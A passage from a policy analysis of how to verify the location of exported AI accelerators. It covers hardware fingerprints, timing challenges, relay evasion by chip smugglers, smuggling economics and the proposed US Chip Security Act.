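Alpay and Alpay accept that network timing alone is vulnerable to relays, but write that "the fingerprint closes that gap". The map does rule out a different GPU that has no copy of it. In that respect it is stronger than the rounding differences that Monfared and colleagues use, which are the same on all chips of the same model.

But the registered chip can still make the map at another site while an ordinary computer answers the network test. The 169 devices that located the B200 timed only replies from an open port on the host, so their results would be the same if the GPU were connected to that host by 10,000 kilometres of fibre.

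A relay over that distance would add a tenth of a second, or 4 per cent, to the 2.5 seconds that a map takes, but Alpay and Alpay set no deadline for the map.

The paper is inconsistent about whether it must address this case. Its adversary is a provider who may lie about where the data centre is, which would include an owner with a relay. But its enforcement section ends by claiming only that the certificate works "for cooperative hosts". That narrower claim is sound, because a cooperative host wouldn't set up a relay, but export control needs a test that also works on uncooperative hosts.

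### Putting the fingerprint inside the timed exchange

Tee and Happel have the verifier time the fingerprint itself, so a nearby computer can't answer the timing test alone while a distant chip supplies the fingerprint with no time limit.

Their warning that an uneven or shortened run time could hide extra travel time still applies. They also require that nobody can produce the fingerprint in time "without live access to the chip", which they call a difficult condition. Even a program that meets this condition doesn't stop a relay, because a relay gives the decoy live access to the chip, so the deadline has to stop it.

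For a single exchange of this kind,

distance from the landmark to the chip ≤ 150 km × (*T* − *C*)

where *T* is the response time in milliseconds and *C* is the shortest time in which the registered chip can produce the fingerprint. This looks like the rule for an ordinary challenge, but *C* is now a property of one known chip. The verifier no longer has to guess the speed of the best accelerator the smuggler might own. Timing records from the factory also become more useful, since the chip that made them is the one that has to answer.

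Because of noise, two runs with the same seed produce slightly different fingerprints. Even a slight difference changes the digest completely, so the verifier can't compare digests. The chip could instead send a digest before the deadline and the full fingerprint afterwards. The verifier would then check that the fingerprint matches the digest and is close enough to the record. This keeps the timed message short and stops the owner from altering the result after the deadline.

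### How short could the program be?

The next table shows how far away the registered chip could be if its owner can make it finish sooner than the verifier assumes. The distances assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, with no added network delay or variation in delay.

| Run time | Distance hidden by finishing 1% sooner | Distance hidden by finishing 10% sooner |
|---|---|---|
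| 2,900 ms | 4,350 km | anywhere on Earth |
| 150 ms | 225 km | 2,250 km |
| 10 ms | 15 km | 150 km |

Laor and colleagues built a prototype in which parts of the GPU race to acquire a lock, much like Tee and Happel's race to a counter. It took 150 milliseconds and correctly identified a machine among ten with the same processor 98 per cent of the time. Laor and Oren developed the idea further in *LockedApart*, where it ran 16 times as fast as the original drawing method on six identical machines with Nvidia GTX 1650s. They have not yet tested how stable the fingerprints are over time. All of these were small consumer GPUs, and nobody has published a comparable result for an H100 or H200.

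The seeded race is hard to store but takes seconds. Measuring an entry in the delay map is much faster. Alpay and Başaran timed 256 reads for each entry in the fingerprints they used for identification, which takes about 29 microseconds on an L40. A verifier could ask for one random entry at a time and allow almost no extra time for the reply. However, the map is easy to store, so a decoy with a copy could look up the entry and answer just as fast.

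### Can the verifier stop the owner from speeding it up?

An owner might have a faster accelerator do most of the computing and use the registered chip only for the parts that depend on its fingerprint. Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann designed their scheme to prevent this. The device computes a checksum of its own memory in many steps. At each step, the fingerprint circuit's output determines which part of memory the device reads next, and the updated checksum becomes the circuit's next input. Because the checksum and the circuit each need the other's latest result, an adversary who split them between two devices would have to send data back and forth at every step, over a connection much slower than the wiring inside the chip.

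The fingerprint stops a faster accelerator from answering in place of the registered chip, but it doesn't slow a relay to the registered chip itself. The whole chip is at the remote site, so every step runs there at full speed, and only the first message and the final answer have to travel. To make the relay add its network delay more than once, the verifier would still need separate rounds, each with a fresh seed.

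Overclocking is harder to deal with. Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues (2014), in *PUFatt*, built on the same scheme and found a way to make overclocking spoil the fingerprint. Their circuit sends the same sum through two identical adders in the processor and records which one finishes each bit first. The result has to settle before the next tick of the clock:

calculation time + settling time < length of one clock cycle

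If the owner raises the clock speed too far, the circuit records wrong values and the chip fails the test.

The margin determines how much the owner can shorten the clock cycle before errors appear. If the left-hand side is 0.95 nanoseconds and a cycle normally lasts one nanosecond, the owner can shorten the cycle by 5 per cent, which saves 145 milliseconds on a 2.9-second job. Detecting a relay from Tokyo to Shanghai would require a margin that stays below 0.4 per cent as heat and voltage change the circuit's speed. In *Time-bounded Authentication of FPGAs*, Majzoobi and Koushanfar adjust the clock using temperature and voltage sensors on the chip, which might help. Kong and colleagues were trying to catch malware that needs extra clock cycles, so they could tolerate a larger margin. Their circuit also requires changes to the processor, so it could protect only future chips.

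It isn't known whether overclocking an H200 changes the outcome of Tee and Happel's race. If it does, the verifier gains some protection, but honest chips also change their clock speeds when they get hot or reach a power limit, and results from the L40 suggest their fingerprints might change too. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier to use delays to identify which of the L40's multiprocessors had made a measurement. It was right 99.2 per cent of the time on an idle chip, but a classifier trained on idle measurements was right only 8.5 per cent of the time under full load, although each multiprocessor's average delay had barely changed. Training on measurements taken under load raised accuracy to 91.4 per cent. A verifier would probably have to fix the chip's operating conditions during the test or record fingerprints under many different ones.

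### Imitating the chip

The remaining shortcut is to calculate the fingerprint without the chip. Majzoobi and Koushanfar allow for this in their scheme for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange. The chip's internal delays are public, so anyone can simulate the right answer, but simulation is slow and only the real chip can answer before the deadline.

Nobody knows how fast the best simulation would be for a GPU. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error because Nvidia keeps the details of its chips secret, and they expect that establishing its security would take several rounds of attempted attacks. Similar circuits give reason for doubt, since Kong and colleagues note that machine learning can predict the answers of most fingerprint circuits based on delays. They scramble their own circuit's output for that reason. Tee and Happel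 suggest preparing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a smuggler who has learned to imitate the known ones could still face an unfamiliar one.

The most useful missing number is how much the run time varies, and it is much easier to get. Tee and Happel report a run time of about 2.9 seconds but not its variation. Someone could repeat their test on the same kind of chip at several temperatures, power limits and clock speeds, recording every run time. This would show whether one chip's run time varies by less than the 0.4 per cent that a relay from Tokyo to Shanghai adds at the speed of light. It would also show whether an overclocked chip still produces the right fingerprint.

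## What would relaying cost a smuggler, and what would the challenge still prove?

A relay that meets the deadline hides where the computing took place, but an accelerator still had to do it. If the verifier challenges 1,000 registered chips at the same moment and gets 1,000 correct answers on time, about 1,000 accelerators must have been working for whoever holds the keys, even if none of them was at its declared site.

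### Counting accelerators by testing them at once

The count is valid only if the challenges can't share work. Each device needs its own nonce, or one answer would work for every decoy. Each challenge also has to keep a whole accelerator busy until the deadline. A single chain of squarings wouldn't do this because it leaves most of the chip idle, so one remote chip could run chains for many decoys at once.

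A faster chip can still answer for several decoys. If an H100 takes 2.9 seconds to complete the challenge and the deadline allows 5 per cent more time, a GB200 that is 2.4 times as fast needs 1.2 seconds per answer. It can compute two answers in a row with 0.6 seconds left for forwarding, so 500 GB200s could pass for 1,000 H100s.

The smuggler can't reduce the total amount of work, though. The 1,000 challenges need 2,900 seconds of H100 time, so finishing them in 3.045 seconds takes the computing power of at least 952 H100s, whichever chips supply it. The test is therefore better at measuring computing power than at counting chips. To count chips, the verifier would need to include a hardware fingerprint in the challenge, so that each registered chip had to complete its own challenge.

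The verifier also has to keep the time of the test secret, because a smuggler who knew it could rent accelerators from a cloud company for an hour. Testing every registered chip in the world at once would make borrowing even harder, since other owners' chips would be busy with their own challenges. Testing 100,000 chips for three seconds each would use only 83 chip-hours.

### Three remote chips for a thousand decoys

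The count fails if the verifier spreads its tests out. A thousand decoys that each face one three-second test a day need 3,000 seconds of chip time. If the tests never overlapped, a single remote chip could run them all in 3.5 per cent of the day's 86,400 seconds.

Tests sent at random times sometimes overlap. With one remote chip, about 34 of the 1,000 daily tests would arrive while it was busy. With two, the smuggler would miss a test roughly every other day, and with three, about once in five months. An occasional miss would look like an honest chip's late reply.

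| For 1,000 decoys | Tests at random times | All tests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Remote accelerators needed | about 3 | 1,000 H100s, or 500 GB200s |
| Smuggled chips that must stop work | none, if the smuggler reserves 3 | nearly all, unless he has as many spare |
| What a pass proves | a few accelerators exist | the computing power of about 952 H100s exists |

Spreading the tests out is also worse for honest owners. Chips that train a model together have to wait for one another, so a three-second test of one chip can pause the whole group. Testing 1,000 chips separately each day would stop their training run for 50 minutes a day, while testing them all at once would stop it for three seconds.

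Simultaneous tests would be especially awkward for a smuggler who resells the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a statistical estimate of smuggling into China, assumes that about 82 per cent of the smuggled chips go through dealers and brokers there. A dealer could answer randomly timed tests by keeping three chips and selling the rest. If the tests were simultaneous, he would have to keep about as many accelerators as he sold, or persuade every customer to stay connected and interrupt their work whenever a nonce arrived.

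### What the smuggler has to pay for

The resale price limits how much a smuggler can spend on hiding a chip. In one case that Epoch AI lists, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. The markup was about $26,500 per chip in the first sale and $10,400 in the second, before the smuggler's other costs.

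The cost of extracting a working key from a chip could use up that margin, but nobody has published a figure. If it were more than about $10,000 per chip, a sale like the second one would lose money. If extraction damaged the chip, the smuggler couldn't sell it.

The other costs are low for a large operation. A decoy only has to sign and forward short messages. A smuggler needs a private line only if the deadline is too tight for the public internet. Even at the top of IAPS's price range, a 100-kilometre line shared by 1,000 chips costs $117 per chip per month. A smuggler with ten chips would pay 100 times as much per chip for the same line, so tight deadlines raise the cost per chip most for small smugglers.

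A smuggler who relays tests also has to keep operating after the chips are shipped. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country, relabel the chips and ship them to China, after which the shell company disappears. Regular tests would force that company to maintain a site with electricity, a network connection and working decoys for as long as the verifier kept checking. If the site closed, all the company's chips would fail their tests at once.

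### Traces that don't depend on timing

A site full of decoys uses far too little electricity to pass for a site full of real chips. A thousand H100s running at their 700-watt limit draw 700 kilowatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, while a thousand decoys might need a few kilowatts. The smuggler could run heaters to make up the difference. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $613,000 a year, or $613 per chip, which he could afford. Without heaters, he would be easy to find from the electricity bill, unless the meter also covered other customers in the building.

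The relay's messages are another clue. The verifier chose when to send the nonces, so an investigator with the site's traffic records could look for outgoing messages that follow the same timetable. Because the messages are small, the smuggler can hide this pattern by sending similar ones all day.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring the uplink, the connection between a data centre and the outside world, instead of each accelerator. A monitor there would record the forwarded messages if the site had no other outside connection. Investigators could also look for a new private line or a sudden change of network route soon after the chips arrived. Honest operators change their routes too, so these signs would justify questions but wouldn't prove relaying.

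A relay does not hide a chip's shipment, which can be tracked before the chip is switched on. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites a Reuters report. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks are weak at this stage, since a chip in a crate or a warehouse gives little or no timing information.

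Physical inspection gives the clearest answer, because an inspector can open the server and see whether the accelerator is there. Inspecting a sample can be enough. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing, checking 22 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. Finding a decoy would also be strong evidence of wrongdoing, since an honest owner has no reason to keep a chip's secret key in another device.

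Counting chips can also raise suspicion. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Megaspeed replied that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business.

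Inspectors have to arrive without much warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment away first. A smuggler with decoys could also borrow accelerators for the day, so inspectors should check that each chip is the registered one.

### How pings compare with inspections

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) prefers pings to inspections, based on more than 10 million simulated scenarios. The other methods it considered were mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and working out a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that all of these fall short on security.

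Feldgoise expects pings to produce leads for investigators and to make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He also says pings have "serious limitations" and recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary from a free-market think tank, takes several of these limits from CSET's own report. Some controlled chips lack the protected area that would hold the key and sign the replies. Chips can also lose their connection, which leaves the verifier without a measurement. CSET's figures for the number of landmarks range from 39 to 500. CSET recommends signing in firmware as a compromise between software, which would be cheap but insecure, and dedicated hardware, which would be safest but would exclude chips already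 sold.

CSET's cost ranking depends on how often a diverted chip fails its ping. If most smugglers had decoys with working keys, pings would fail to detect missing chips that an inspector would notice, and pinging, though cheaper, could find fewer diverted chips per dollar than inspection. A performance challenge would restore some of pinging's advantage only if the deadline was tight enough to catch the relay.

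R Street Institute raises two further objections. A new communication path into the protected part of the chip could expose customers' data to attack, and a smuggler could evade the test by putting chips where the location estimate is ambiguous. Such evasion doesn't require a stolen key. A ping accurate to 100 kilometres may not reveal that a chip declared just outside China's border is running just inside it.

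### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by a vote of 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. The bill would now give the Commerce Department one year from enactment, rather than the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad.

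Under the committee's text, which Rehman quotes, such a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and regular on-site audits would count. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), also mentions legal attestations, in which a company declares that it has followed the rules. A ping can be relayed, but it is still harder to fake than a signed statement.

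The bill also requires companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it may legally be, and to report any evidence of spoofing or tampering. But a successful relay would produce a confirmation, so companies would have nothing to report unless they found the decoy some other way.

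Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so a performance challenge might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passed, if at all. CBO expects the whole bill to need ten more employees at BIS and $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write rules, handle licences and prepare reports, and could not also investigate the 135 false alarms a day that daily tests of 100,000 chips produced in the earlier example.

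CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, responds to opponents' claim that the bill would force manufacturers to build in kill switches by saying that it forbids them. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. That clause answers the opponents' objection but does not ban kill switches.

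As of 4 December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it among three chip bills that might be added to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

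### What the industry says

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposes the act. In July 2025 it and other groups asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia seems to have been more positive in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster's account is easier to believe now that Nvidia has announced it will require newer cloud companies abroad to use its location software.

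The two positions may concern different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Timing a signed reply already works on H100s, but nobody has published a trial on an accelerator of an attack by a decoy with a stolen key. "Untested" therefore still fairly describes how well such a system would resist that attack.

Nvidia has also questioned whether there is much smuggling to stop. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told MIT Technology Review in October that governments and the media had found only "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. That is hard to accept given Epoch AI's figures, in which the publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

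Epoch AI estimates the true total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method, scaling up the known cases of diverted chips, gave about 530,000, and a second, estimating sales by dealers inside China, gave about 700,000. The main uncertainty is what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for 10 to 80 per cent.

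### Does a check that can be relayed help or mislead?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it raises their costs. They would use timing checks first and send inspectors when something looks wrong. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security likewise recommended combining location software with stricter customer vetting and a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands.

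Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues instead that honest companies would bear most of the cost while organised smugglers sent their pings through proxies, which he calls "regulatory theater". Proxies would help a smuggler only if the decoy held the key. Hoefer also points out that a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Knowing the chip's location wouldn't show which, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can generally rent computing power abroad legally.

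The value of a check that some smugglers can relay depends a good deal on what BIS does with the sites that pass. If ten of 100 sites have sent their chips to China and BIS inspects ten sites at random each year, it finds one of the diverted sites on average. Suppose BIS adds a timing test that catches every smuggler without a working relay. If two of the ten have one, the test exposes the other eight. The share of diverted sites among those that pass is then 2 in 92, down from 10 in 100, so a pass is real evidence, though not proof, that a site has not diverted its chips.

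BIS might stop visiting sites that pass, perhaps to save money, which would leave the two smugglers with relays safer than they were before the test existed. BIS would still catch eight smugglers instead of one, but that advantage would shrink as more smugglers acquired relays. Once more than nine in ten could relay, the test alone would catch fewer smugglers than the random inspections it had replaced, and every site that passed would have a record of successful checks to reassure investigators.

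BIS can avoid this by still inspecting some passing sites at random. It would catch a few relays and, just as usefully, learn how common they were. The Chip Security Act leaves that decision to the Commerce Department, which could accept pings as the only mechanism.
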